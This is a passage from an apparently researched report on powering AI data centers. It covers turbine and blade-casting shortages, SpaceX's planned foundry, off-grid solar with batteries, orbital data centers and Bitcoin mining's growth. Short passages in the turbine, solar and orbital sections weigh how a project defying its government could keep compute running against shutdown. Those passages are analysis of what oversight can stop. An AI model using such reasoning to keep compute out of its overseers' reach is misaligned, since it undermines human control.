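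The permanent turbines, by contrast, were late even though xAI had a permit, political support and plenty of money. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, now plans to cast its own turbine blades.

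## The gas-turbine shortage and SpaceX's plan to cast its own blades

A developer that builds its own gas plant avoids the utility's queue but has to wait for turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most of the world's large gas turbines. At the end of September 2026, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 122 GW, about six years of work at its target of roughly 20 GW a year. Paying more does little to shorten the wait, partly because the makers depend on a handful of foundries for the blades in the hottest part of the turbine. Elon Musk's SpaceX plans to cast its own blades, but analysts expect that to take about four years.

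### Why on-site power means a second wait

Developers and utilities need the same gas turbines. Entergy alone is building or proposing ten gas plants for Meta, and utilities around the world are ordering turbines for other customers. S&P Global expects on-site sources to meet a quarter of new US data center demand by 2030. Those sources would have to supply more than 20 GW, mostly from gas, which is more than GE Vernova's target for a year's turbine output.

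Small turbines are scarce too, because many are jet engines adapted for use on the ground. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX starts in-house turbine blade manufacturing to boost gas-powered generator output* reports that airlines were already short of engines before data center developers started buying them. Buyers of new turbine generators may now have to wait into 2030.

### The machines a developer can choose from

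An on-site plant can use any of four main kinds of generator. The sizes and efficiencies below are typical. Efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity.

| Machine | Size of one unit | Efficiency | What limits supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbine in a combined-cycle plant | 250–600 MW, plus about half as much again from steam | 60–64% | Hot-section blades; slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling in mid-2026 |
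| Aeroderivative turbine, based on a jet engine | 30–100 MW | 36–44% | Hot-section blades, which airlines also need |
| Piston engine | 2–20 MW | 42–50% | Engine factories; no large turbine blades |
| Fuel cell, which makes electricity from gas without burning it | Under 1 MW, combined into larger plants | 50–60% | A few specialized factories; no turbine blades |

Fuel efficiency matters less to an AI developer than to a utility. At a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, fuel costs about $23 per MWh in a 60%-efficient plant and $34 in a 40%-efficient one. For a campus drawing a constant gigawatt, the difference is about $100 million a year, just over 1% of what Epoch AI estimates such a campus costs to run. A developer would pay that to start a few months earlier. But the less efficient plant also burns 50% more gas, so the local pipeline may not be able to supply it.

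A campus powered by small turbines also needs less spare capacity. An off-grid campus with a 1 GW load would need three 500 MW turbines, or 1,500 MW, to keep running if one failed. With 50 MW turbines, it would need 22, or 1,100 MW, to keep running even if two failed at once.

A developer can also build a combined-cycle plant in stages. The gas turbine produces about two-thirds of the power and can run by itself while workers finish the steam equipment. The plant then delivers some of its power sooner, but the developer still has to wait for the gas turbine.

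### How long the order books are

GE Vernova combines firm orders and slot reservations in one total. Customers pay for a slot reservation to hold a place in the production schedule before signing an order. This total rose from 55 to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). At that time, chief executive Scott Strazik expected it to approach 70 GW by December, according to Utility Dive, but it reached 83 GW. The 2026 figures come from Boursorama's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street* (2026).

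| End of | GE Vernova's orders and reservations |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 GW |
| September 2025 | 62 GW |
| December 2025 | 83 GW |
| June 2026 | 116 GW |
| September 2026 | 122 GW |
| December 2026 | At least 130 GW (company forecast) |

The total nearly doubled in the year to September 2026, even though the company kept delivering turbines. The queue's growth slowed from 21 GW in the last quarter of 2025 to 6 GW in the third quarter of 2026.

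The German company Siemens Energy, which will soon be renamed Omterra, had firm orders for about 60 GW at the end of March 2026. An executive told S&P Global that it was "booked out" until its 2028 fiscal year and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. Counting reservations, the company expected to have commitments for 90 to 100 GW by the end of September. Together with GE Vernova's 122 GW, that is more than twice the record demand on the Texas grid.

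A new buyer may wait less than the six years that GE Vernova's order book implies, because output is rising and some customers reserve turbines for later years, which can leave earlier slots open. The Siemens Energy dates suggest a wait of roughly three or four years for a large turbine ordered in mid-2026. The developer can prepare the site in the meantime, but still has to install and test the turbine after it arrives.

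Some of these customers may never build their plants, but the order books are probably much less speculative than the Texas grid queue, because customers pay substantial sums for a place in them. Siemens Energy's cash flow before tax rose from €4.66 billion to €8.8 billion in the year to September 2026, partly because customers made advance payments and new reservations, according to *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı* (2026). The company expects to turn reservations into firm orders within six to twelve months on average. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, developers might give up their slots, but other customers would probably want many of them.

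Both companies are expanding. GE Vernova has added hundreds of factory workers and new machines, and tED magazine attributes part of Siemens Energy's record revenue in the spring of 2026 to progress in adding capacity. Even so, the Siemens Energy executive says the market remains "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained". Manufacturers also have reason to expand cautiously, because US turbine orders collapsed after a boom around 2000 and left them with excess factory space.

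A rich developer can pay more for turbines, but so can its competitors. GE Vernova told investors in October 2025 that reservations carried higher prices and margins than its existing orders (StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025)). Turbines are such a small part of a data center's cost that the developer could afford to pay double for them. It could also buy another customer's production slot, if the contract allows it, or an existing turbine. Musk has reportedly bought a fleet of portable gas and diesel turbines for about $1 billion (Tom's Hardware).

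### Transformers

A gigawatt campus usually needs large transformers even if it has its own power plant. They often take two years or more to arrive, because manufacturers design them for each site and wind much of the copper by hand.

Turbine makers are responding to this shortage by buying parts suppliers. GE Vernova took full ownership of the transformer maker Prolec in 2026, and in October it agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, which has 11 factories and supplies more than 800 utilities and data center operators (Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (2026)). Trench makes bushings, which insulate a live conductor where it passes through a transformer's metal casing, and coils that stabilize the grid. According to finanzen.at's *GE Vernova* (2026), the company wants more control over its supply of these parts.

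The Trench deal won't close until late 2027. Prolec's expansion is similarly slow. About $300 million is going into its US and Mexican factories, with spending peaking in 2026 to support sales in 2028. Even a company with about $17 billion in cash and decades of experience with electrical equipment found it better to buy an existing supplier than to start a new one.

### How a foundry makes a single-crystal blade

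A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through rows of airfoils. The stationary ones, called vanes, direct the gas onto blades that spin a shaft. According to Mint (2026), parts in the turbine's hot section have to withstand 1,650 to 1,980°C. The nickel alloys used in these parts start to melt at about 1,300 to 1,400°C, so the blades need both cooler air flowing through narrow internal channels and a ceramic coating to keep them from melting.

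The spinning also pulls hard on each blade. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, or grains, and at high temperatures it slowly stretches and cracks where they meet. Foundries reduce this weakness by controlling how the metal solidifies:

- **Equiaxed castings** have grains pointing in all directions and suit cooler parts.
- **Directionally solidified castings** have long grains running from one end of the blade to the other, so few boundaries lie across the direction of the pull.
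- **Single-crystal castings** have no grain boundaries at all and suit the hottest blades.

To cast a single-crystal blade, the foundry first makes a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels. It injects wax around the core to form the outside of the blade, then dips the wax in ceramic slurry repeatedly, letting each layer dry, to build up a strong shell. Workers melt out the wax and fire the shell, leaving a hollow mold with the core inside.

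A vacuum furnace pours molten alloy into the mold, which stands on a cooled plate. Crystals grow upward from the plate, and a narrow spiral passage lets only one of them into the blade. The furnace then lowers the mold out of its hot zone at a few millimeters a minute so that this crystal grows through the whole blade. Afterward, workers break off the shell, dissolve the core with chemicals, heat-treat the blade and check it for stray crystals and other flaws.

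A small error at any stage can ruin the blade. If the core shifts slightly, one wall becomes too thin. If the mold cools unevenly, a second crystal forms. If the process had ten steps and each succeeded 95% of the time, only about 60% of the blades would be good. If one of those steps succeeded only 80% of the time, the share of good blades would fall to about 50%.

Nigel Chiang, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, expects a new production line to scrap more than half its blades for a long time (iDNES.cz, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal). Raising the share of good blades from 50% to 80% would get 60% more usable blades from the same furnaces. Established foundries have spent years learning to do this and guard their methods closely. A competitor can't work out the process from a finished blade, because the foundry destroys the wax and the core in making it.

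Learning is also slow because one batch of blades often takes 60 to 90 weeks from start to finish, according to Tom's Hardware. A new foundry that waited for each batch to finish before correcting the next would complete only two or three in four years. In practice it would overlap batches and test individual steps much sooner, but some mistakes appear only in the finished part or after long use in a turbine.

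Howmet, Precision Castparts, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters dominate turbine blade casting. Sheila Kahyaoglu of the investment bank Jefferies puts the market for aerospace and industrial turbine engine products at $10 billion in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Blade Plan Knocks Howmet As HWM Suffers Steepest Slide*. Mint reports that specialized foundries are fully booked through 2029–2030.

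### The plan for Bastrop

Between March and June 2026, SpaceX bought about 830 acres in Bastrop, Texas, roughly 30 miles east of Austin, next to its Starlink satellite internet factory. It then advertised jobs for a "blades and vanes foundry", and Vaughan reported the plan in *SpaceX Lays Groundwork For Turbine-Blade Factory to Solve Data Center Power Crunch*. A copy of one advertisement at Zero G Talent covers all three kinds of casting and names gas turbines as the product.

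Musk confirmed the plan on August 29, 2026. "The limiting factor for nat gas turbine production is casting the blades & vanes," he wrote. He claimed that SpaceX could bring turbines online up to 18 months sooner by casting these parts itself. He expects to need gas for several more years while SpaceX and Tesla expand their production of solar panels.

Texas economic development records describe a $280 million project covering more than 1 million square feet, according to Foundry Management & Technology's *I've Got a Job for You*. SpaceX had not announced a completion date by early September, and its environmental filings with the state were still pending.

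SpaceX has relevant experience from its Raptor rocket engines, which contain turbine pumps. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley says their castings use the same alloys and furnaces as parts for data center turbines. One foundry could therefore serve both businesses. But a rocket engine runs for minutes at a time, while a turbine powering a data center may run for more than 8,000 hours a year. Even for rockets, SpaceX "spent so many years on the turbine blade cracking problem", Musk wrote in a post quoted in BASENOR's *SpaceX's Turbine Blade Problem* (2026).

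SpaceX also has an advantage over a foundry that sells to others. If it casts blades mainly for its own turbines, it can tolerate a lot of scrap at first, because delays in getting power cost it far more than wasted metal. Morgan Stanley and Bernstein expect it to produce for itself rather than become a major supplier.

### Whether it could save 18 months

According to iDNES.cz's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, a completely new operation could take at least four years. Specialized vacuum furnaces alone take more than two years to arrive, and training the staff adds months. Kahyaoglu also estimates, based on industry checks, that it will take about four years before SpaceX has products. The industry is small, so these estimates may come from some of the same people, and established suppliers have an interest in making their work sound hard to copy.

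Musk's 18-month saving could fit either a quick or a slow start to blade production, because he did not say which turbines he was comparing. For a turbine ordered now, the saving depends on when the existing foundries have spare capacity. If they are fully booked until the end of 2030, SpaceX would need to produce good blades by mid-2029, less than three years after Musk's announcement, to be 18 months ahead.

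| SpaceX's first usable blades | Saving if other foundries are full through 2030 | Saving if they are full only through 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2029 | 18 months | 6 months |
| August 2030, four years after the announcement | 4 months | None |

SpaceX could beat the four-year estimate if it ordered furnaces before the announcement or could use ones it already has for rocket parts. Deutsche Bank suggests that SpaceX could also team up with an established blade maker such as Howmet or Precision Castparts. This would give it access to experienced staff and proven methods, but it would depend on one of the companies it was trying to bypass.

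The foundry could make financial sense even if it is likely to miss Musk's target. At Cleanview's estimate of $10 to $12 million in yearly revenue per megawatt, starting a 1 GW campus four months earlier would bring in an extra $3.3 to $4 billion. The foundry's reported cost is less than a tenth of that, so SpaceX's willingness to invest is only weak evidence that the foundry will work on time.

### What SpaceX would still have to buy

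Even if SpaceX cast its own blades, it would still need a compressor, combustion chambers, rotor, generator and control system, all made to fit together. Unless it designed its own turbine, it would also need a turbine maker to share the blade's design and approve SpaceX's version. A maker might agree in return for extra blades if a lack of them is what is limiting its production. Manufacturing Today's *Why SpaceX is moving into gas turbine manufacturing* notes that nobody has independently proven the 18-month claim, and the blades would need engineering work, testing and certification even after the foundry was finished.

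Musk's estimate assumes that every other part can arrive 18 months sooner too. If SpaceX had enough blades but the turbine maker had no spare rotors or assembly-line space, production would speed up only until it hit that limit. The power plant would still need transformers, a gas pipeline and an air permit. xAI was able to delay getting a permit at Southaven, but it could not run the turbines without gas.

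A developer in a hurry can avoid the blade shortage by buying piston engines or fuel cells, but replacing 1 GW of turbines with 10 MW engines would take 100 engines plus spares. Buying a mix of machines from several manufacturers is probably faster than building a new foundry, but it leaves the developer dependent on more companies, each with other customers' orders to fill.

For a project acting against its government's will, the small number of suppliers is a bigger problem than the price. Governments could cut off most new large turbines by stopping sales from three manufacturers. Existing turbines would keep running for a while, but a large turbine that runs almost constantly typically needs its hot section overhauled after about three or four years. A working foundry could supply the replacement blades, so SpaceX's casting project may eventually do more to keep its existing turbines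 running than to bring new ones online.

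## Leaving the grid: solar fields with batteries, and data centers in orbit

A developer could in theory build enough solar panels and batteries to power an AI campus in about two years, without relying on a utility, a gas pipeline or a turbine maker. A 1 GW campus would need about 45 square miles of panels, and the best-documented working example is far smaller. SpaceX and Google have also studied data centers in orbit, which would not need a utility but would require launching thousands of tonnes of hardware for each gigawatt.

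### What a month without power costs

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, compared four ways to supply a site with 100,000 H100 chips and a design load of about 131 MW:

- a grid connection;
- an islanded gas plant with diesel backup;
- islanded solar panels and batteries that distribute alternating current (AC), like the grid;
- the same panels and batteries distributing direct current (DC).

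Panels and batteries produce DC, and chips run on it. An AC system converts the power to AC and back, which wastes some of it and requires expensive inverters. Newkirk and colleagues find that an all-DC system costs 18% less on average.

They divided the continental United States into 4,317 hexagons and simulated the site at the center of each one, with local weather, gas prices and electricity rates. For each option they calculated the levelized cost of energy, the constant price at which a power supply would cover all its costs over its lifetime. They then added the value of the computing that the developer loses while it waits for power:

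VLC_t = N × p × H_t

Here N is the number of chips, p is the rental price per chip-hour, and H_t is the number of hours without power in year t. The speed-adjusted cost of energy counts this loss as if it were a construction expense:

Speed-adjusted cost = Σ [(C_cap,t + C_op,t + VLC_t) ÷ (1+r)^(t+0.5)] ÷ Σ [E_t ÷ (1+r)^(t+0.5)]

C_cap,t and C_op,t are the building and running costs in year t, E_t is the electricity delivered that year, and r is the discount rate, normally 7%, which makes later costs count for less.

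At $2.40 per chip-hour, a month's delay (730 hours) for a site with 100,000 chips costs about $175 million in lost computing. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, DC solar power costs $270 per MWh. The site would use roughly 880,000 MWh a year, so if grid power cost $60 per MWh, solar would cost an extra $185 million a year, slightly more than one month of lost computing. Over 25 years, with discounting, the extra cost of solar equals about 12 months of lost computing, so solar would be the better choice if it arrived more than a year before the grid connection.

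### Where solar comes out cheapest

| Option | Assumed time to power | Share of locations where it is cheapest, counting delay | Same, if gas takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar and batteries | 24 months | 85% | About 55% |
| AC solar and batteries | 24 months | None | None |
| Islanded gas | About 48 months | Almost none | 35% |
| Grid connection | 30–60 months, depending on the region | 15% | 9% |

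A gas plant takes 40 to 42 months to build, but Newkirk and colleagues assume that turbines take 36 months to arrive and that 30% of the work can't start until they do, which brings the total to about four years.

If speed doesn't matter, the grid is generally the cheapest option. Even when speed matters, it is cheapest in places such as East Texas and Georgia, where industrial power costs less than $60 per MWh and a connection takes about three years. Maine has some of the country's weakest sunlight and its shortest connection times, so the grid is cheapest there too.

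The cost of off-grid solar power depends more on a location's worst five days of the year than on its average sunshine, because the batteries have to last through those days. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but power costs $210 per MWh at the Colorado site and $610 at the California site.

### How far to trust the result

The weakest input is the wait for a grid connection. Newkirk and colleagues had no systematic data on how long large customers wait, so they used the median wait for power plants, which go through a different process. By the rough estimate given earlier, a 1 GW campus in PJM might get full power in 19 to 43 months. At the short end of that range, the grid connection would be ready before the solar field. Solar would have a clear advantage only if the wait were longer than about three years.

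They also leave out the cost of the grid upgrades that a new data center requires. This omission favors the grid, but it matters much less. At the $1.2 billion per gigawatt seen in Dominion's area, upgrades for a 131 MW site would cost about $157 million, which is less than the value of one month of lost computing.

The rental price is more debatable. At $1.61 per chip-hour, solar would be cheaper in half the locations and the grid in the other half. Sarı's median price for chips of the H100's generation was almost exactly $1.61 in November 2026. But a new site would probably use newer chips, and a GB300 at $5.45 an hour earns about as much per kilowatt as an H100 at $2.40.

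But lost rent overstates the loss from a delay, because a developer that knows its power will be late can also postpone buying chips and buildings, which account for about $2.00 of the GB300's $5.45. If the same share applied to the H100, the loss would be about $1.52 per chip-hour, or $110 million a month, and the grid would be the better choice in slightly more than half the country. A company in a close race might still value its computing at well above the market price.

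The solar designs supply full power in 99% of hours. The remaining 88 hours a year would cost about $21 million in lost rent, a small loss for a training site. But those hours could all fall in one cloudy spell of nearly four days, which would be a serious problem for a site that serves customers. Newkirk and colleagues find that raising availability to 99.9% would cost more than the extra computing is worth in every place they studied.

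Their typical weather year is slightly optimistic, too. When they designed systems for real years from 2010 to 2023, costs were about 4.5% higher.

Gas can also be much faster than they assume. xAI brought 1.7 GW of turbines to Southaven in less than a year, half the time they allow for solar, though it had no air permit and used turbines that fit on trailers. The model covers only newly ordered turbines, not piston engines, fuel cells or sites that combine solar with gas.

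### Combining solar with gas

An earlier study, published in December 2024 by Baranko and colleagues from Paces, Scale Microgrids and Stripe, did look at such combinations. It found that a site that got 44% of its energy from solar would cost about the same as one that ran entirely on off-grid gas, according to pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024). The researchers put the extra cost of a 90% solar site at $23 per MWh in North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*.

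Adding a small gas plant to an all-solar system saves a lot of money because generators can cover the worst week of the year. Without them, the developer has to buy enough batteries for that week, and most of them sit fully charged for much of the time. The site needs the same kinds of equipment as a gas-powered campus but burns much less fuel, so an interruption in the gas supply matters less when the sun is shining.

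In March 2026, S&P Global found a much larger gap, with a combined-cycle gas plant at $61 per MWh and solar with batteries at $130, before tax credits. Baranko and colleagues probably found a smaller gap partly because they compared their sites with less efficient off-grid turbines, and because their sites still used some gas. Even at $270 per MWh, the Permian Basin figure, computing would cost only about 16% more than at the grid price Epoch AI assumes.

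Supplying power through winter is harder than through a cloudy week, because charging batteries in summer for use months later is very expensive. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes using surplus solar power to make hydrogen and storing it in underground salt caverns. For a 1 GW campus, this would save an estimated $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone. However, the developer would be limited to places with suitable salt deposits and would have another complicated plant to build.

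### Land and panels for 1 GW

One of Newkirk and colleagues' designs, for a 65.3 MW site in southern California, has 447 MW of panels and 264 MW of four-hour batteries. Scaled up to 1 GW, it would have about 6.8 GW of panels and 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries. The panels' peak output must be nearly seven times the design load because they also have to charge the batteries for the night and for bad weather.

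At 4.17 acres per megawatt, the solar field would cover about 28,500 acres, or 45 square miles, nearly twice the area of Manhattan. If each panel produced 600 watts, the site would need 11.4 million of them.

The earlier study, *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025), gives a similar answer. Its layout for a 500 MW site that gets most of its energy from solar covers 19.7 square miles and would use about 5 million panels. Doubling this for a 1 GW site gives 39 square miles and 10 million panels. Vernon calculates in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* that a 1 GW site getting 1% of its energy from generators would need 5.3 GW of panels in Yuma, Arizona, and 8.5 GW in San Antonio, Texas.

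Vernon puts the cost in Yuma at about $7 billion per gigawatt, including a federal tax credit. That is more than twice what Entergy's newest gas plants cost, but only about 15% of what Foxconn expects a 1 GW data center to cost.

Baranko and colleagues found enough suitable land in the Southwest for 1,200 GW of data centers, all of it close enough to a gas pipeline for backup. Private owners hold 95% of the parcels, so the developer avoids a federal land review but may have to negotiate with many people. Newkirk and colleagues assume that buying land causes no delay.

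The 24-month schedule may also be too short for a gigawatt. Newkirk and colleagues base it on Baranko's study and on interviews with experts, one of whom estimated 16 to 24 months for a large solar and battery project. A 6.8 GW field is several times larger than a normal project of that kind. Crews would have to put up about 31,000 panels a day to install all 11.4 million in one year.

### What an off-grid site still needs from others

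| Need | Amount for 1 GW | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | About 45 square miles | Landowners, and county or city zoning boards |
| Panels | About 11 million | Mostly Asian manufacturers, and the governments that set tariffs and export rules |
| Batteries | About 16 gigawatt-hours | Mostly Chinese manufacturers, under the same kinds of rules |
| Builders | Enough crews for about 31,000 panels a day | Contractors with other customers |
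| Backup fuel | None for all-solar designs; about a tenth of the energy in a 90% solar design | A pipeline or diesel supplier, and an air regulator |

Batteries could cause the longest delay. An expert whom Newkirk and colleagues consulted expects a large order of battery materials to take 12 months to arrive from existing suppliers, or 18 to 36 months if export restrictions forced the industry to start production elsewhere. A trade dispute could therefore eliminate solar's speed advantage.

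DC equipment is another risk. Engineers have tested DC data centers in small pilots, but standards are incomplete, some of the safety equipment isn't on the market yet, and most electricians have trained on AC systems. A developer could choose AC instead and pay about a fifth more for electricity.

For a project acting against its government's will, solar has one advantage over gas, which is that once the panels are working, nobody can shut the site down by closing a pipeline or opening a switch at a substation. The government could still send police, cut the fiber-optic cables or block spare parts. It could also easily stop construction, since builders can't hide 45 square miles of panels for two years.

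### What developers have built so far

As of August 2025, Reinhardt knew of no AI data center that ran this way. He recommended starting with 1 MW, running it for several months, deliberately causing faults, and then repeating this at 10 MW and 100 MW. Solar farms have disconnected unexpectedly after grid faults in Texas, California and Australia, and an off-grid site has no larger grid to keep it stable.

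Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Abilene campus, had switched on a small off-grid system by July 2025, working with the battery recycler Redwood Materials and the solar company Erthos. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* reports that the companies had the first units working in about four months. The site was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, slightly better than the 99% that Newkirk and colleagues assume. Crusoe is expanding it from four computing modules to 24. Seven months don't cover a full year of weather, and the system is for small data centers, so the results are weak evidence about a gigawatt campus.

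Most large off-grid projects use gas instead. Troutman's *Off-Grid Data Centers* (2026) finds growing interest among developers, especially in Texas. Oracle plans 1.3 GW of IT power at the Project Jupiter campus, where pipeline delays have held up on-site power, according to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis also reports labor shortages and doubts about reliability across the industry. Some projects with firm turbine orders have failed, and their turbines are coming up for resale, which could help developers still waiting.

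### SpaceX's plan for a million satellites

A satellite in the right orbit can stay in sunlight almost all the time, so it needs far fewer batteries than a solar site on the ground, and no land. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US satellites and their radio frequencies, for permission to launch up to one million orbital data centers. In February, the FCC (2026) accepted the application for filing and asked for public comments by March 6. This began the review but did not allow SpaceX to launch anything.

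SpaceX's one million proposed satellites would orbit at 500 to 2,000 kilometers and communicate by laser, according to Forrester's *SpaceX wants 1m extra satellites* (2026). They would number about 59 times the 16,910 satellites now in orbit, a European Space Agency count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). Competitors have similar but smaller plans. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists applications for up to 88,000 satellites from the startup Starcloud and 51,600 from Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company.

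SpaceX claims that each tonne of satellite could power 100 kilowatts of computing and that launching a million tonnes a year would add 100 gigawatts annually, according to Introl, a company that installs data center equipment. SpaceX plans several versions of the satellite, so the power per satellite isn't settled. A one-tonne satellite with 100 kilowatts could run about 45 GB300 chips, fewer than a single rack on the ground holds. One gigawatt would take 10,000 such satellites.

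At 100 tonnes per launch, a million tonnes a year would mean about 27 launches a day. A gigawatt would need 100 launches, a much more realistic goal for a company that builds its own rockets. But SpaceX expects satellites to last five years, so keeping that gigawatt running would take 20 replacement launches a year.

### What launches would have to cost

Launching the 10,000 tonnes needed for 1 GW would cost $15 billion at an assumed $1,500 per kilogram. Spread over five years, that is $3 billion a year, about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the annual electricity bill for a ground site with 1 GW of IT power. At $200 per kilogram, launches would cost $400 million a year. Launch costs would equal the ground site's electricity bill at about $300 per kilogram.

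Even then, the developer would have to pay for the satellites' solar panels, radiators and lasers, though it would save on land and buildings. The result also depends on SpaceX's weight estimate. If a satellite weighed twice as much for the same computing power, launches would have to cost half as much per kilogram to break even.

### Google's Suncatcher study

Google has published a more detailed design, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), in which 81 satellites would fly together in a cluster with a radius of 1 kilometer. Each would carry TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The satellites would have to stay close together because laser links carry much more data over short distances.

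If each satellite had 100 kilowatts, the cluster would have about 8 megawatts, so a gigawatt would take more than 120 clusters. Google might be able to run a separate group of AI researchers on each cluster, but training a large model across many clusters would also require fast links between them.

In a laboratory test, one pair of Google's transceivers carried 1.6 terabits per second, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026). That total counts both directions, so sending a 2-terabyte model update one way would take 20 seconds. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) points out that Google's study doesn't describe in detail how the satellites would form a network or how well it would perform.

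Google also exposed its chips to the radiation they would receive in five years in orbit. None failed permanently, but radiation can flip bits in a chip's memory and corrupt a calculation. Software can catch many of these errors by checking or repeating the work, which uses some computing power.

### Heat, repairs and collisions

Space is cold, but it has no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can get rid of its heat only by radiating it. For a flat radiator that gives off heat from both sides, the formula is:

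Heat radiated = 2 × ε × σ × area × temperature⁴

The temperature is in kelvins, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin⁴), and ε measures how well the surface radiates, with a maximum of 1. At 50°C and an ε of 0.9, a square meter radiates about 1.1 kilowatts, so a 100-kilowatt satellite would need about 90 square meters of radiator, and more if sunlight or heat from the Earth warmed it. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but the chips would have to tolerate the heat.

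Engineers have proposed several ways to save weight. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* proposes combining solar cells, chips and radiators in the same panels. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) suggests hanging many computing units on a long tether to get 2 to 20 MW from one structure. Bargatin's team also calculated how the tether would move after a micrometeoroid hit it. Both designs are meant for running finished models rather than training new ones.

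*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that ground data centers also depend on technicians to replace broken parts. In orbit, a failed chip would probably stay broken until the whole satellite was replaced. A collision could do far more damage because the fragments would threaten other satellites, and adding a million satellites would make collisions harder to avoid.

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, objected to SpaceX's plan soon after the filing, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*. His company sells computing from data centers on the ground, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

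### Who could stop an orbital data center

An orbital project would avoid utilities, zoning boards and air permits for its power supply, but it would need the FCC's approval and a separate federal license for its launches. The federal government could block the project by refusing either one. The developer would also need chips, a satellite factory and a rocket company. xAI has an advantage because SpaceX is its parent, while most other AI developers would have to buy launches from a competitor or wait for Blue Origin.

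Satellites already in orbit would be harder to shut down than a campus, since nobody can cut off their sunlight. They would still need ground stations to receive instructions and send back results, and a government could seize any on its territory. If it also stopped new launches, most of the computing would be gone in about five years.

Google has proposed test launches as early as 2027. Until SpaceX or Google has run a cluster in orbit for some time, a developer that needs a gigawatt within the next few years will almost certainly have to get that power on the ground.

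## Cryptocurrency mining: fast growth in power use, and the state crackdowns that followed

Bitcoin mining's worldwide power use grew from about 6 GW in mid-2019 to about 21 GW at the end of 2024, often in places where utilities had not planned for it. When China banned mining in 2021, about half of the network's computing power went offline, but almost all of it was back by December. Miners could recover this quickly because their machines are small, self-contained and need little besides electricity. An AI training campus is much harder to move, though a developer could similarly spread automated researchers over many sites.

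### Why miners could move so quickly

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Computers around the world keep a shared record of who owns which bitcoins, and about every ten minutes one of them adds a block of transactions and receives newly created bitcoins as a reward. To win the reward, a computer runs numbers through a fixed formula until one gives a result that starts with enough zeros. Each attempt is called a hash, and the hashrate is the number of attempts per second across the network.

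If more machines join, the network makes the puzzle harder so that blocks still arrive every ten minutes. Miners as a group therefore earn no extra bitcoins by adding machines, and each can only try to make its guesses more cheaply than the others. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), based on a survey of 49 companies, finds that electricity makes up more than 80% of miners' cash operating costs. That figure excludes the cost of the machines, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure for an AI data center, where electricity's share is less than a tenth. But miners clearly have a much stronger reason than AI data centers to go where power is cheap. The median price miners paid for electricity was $45 per MWh, only slightly more than aluminum smelters look for.

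Mining is also easy to interrupt, because a machine makes each guess independently and loses almost nothing if the power goes off. It exchanges so little data that a slow internet connection is enough. Operators often stack the machines in containers, which they can ship fairly quickly and cheaply, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). One model made by MicroBT draws about 3.3 kilowatts, so roughly 300 of them use a megawatt.

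This let miners use power plants and grid connections that had few other customers. The U.S. Energy Information Administration tracked five small, underused plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania whose output rose sharply from 2021 after miners moved in. Two mines at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, can each draw up to 500 MW. Another mine took power directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, an arrangement like the one Amazon later wanted at Susquehanna.

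Few miners left the grid altogether. Off-grid sources supplied only 8.1% of the power in the Cambridge survey, or about 1.2 GW when scaled up to the whole network. Mining machines can run almost anywhere, but a grid connection was usually still the better choice.

### How Cambridge estimates the power

Nobody meters the whole network, but anyone can work out its hashrate from the difficulty of the puzzle and the time between blocks. The Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, which the same research center launched in 2019, converts this rate into power:

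Power = hashrate × energy per hash × PUE

On December 31, 2024, the Bitcoin network computed 795.7 million terahashes (trillion hashes) per second. Cambridge estimated that the average machine used 23.7 joules per terahash and assumed a PUE of 1.10. Multiplying these gives 20.7 GW, or about 182 terawatt-hours a year, close to the 183 that Cambridge published.

The energy per hash is the uncertain part, because miners don't have to report which machines they run. According to the Cambridge index's methodology, the researchers start with more than 100 machine models and remove any that couldn't cover their electricity bill at $50 per MWh. They give new models full weight in the average and reduce the weight in steps over five years. They calculate a lower limit by assuming every miner uses the most efficient machine available, and an upper limit by assuming every miner uses the least efficient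 one that is still profitable. In late January 2024 these limits were 9.1 and 44.0 GW, with a best estimate of 19.0 GW.

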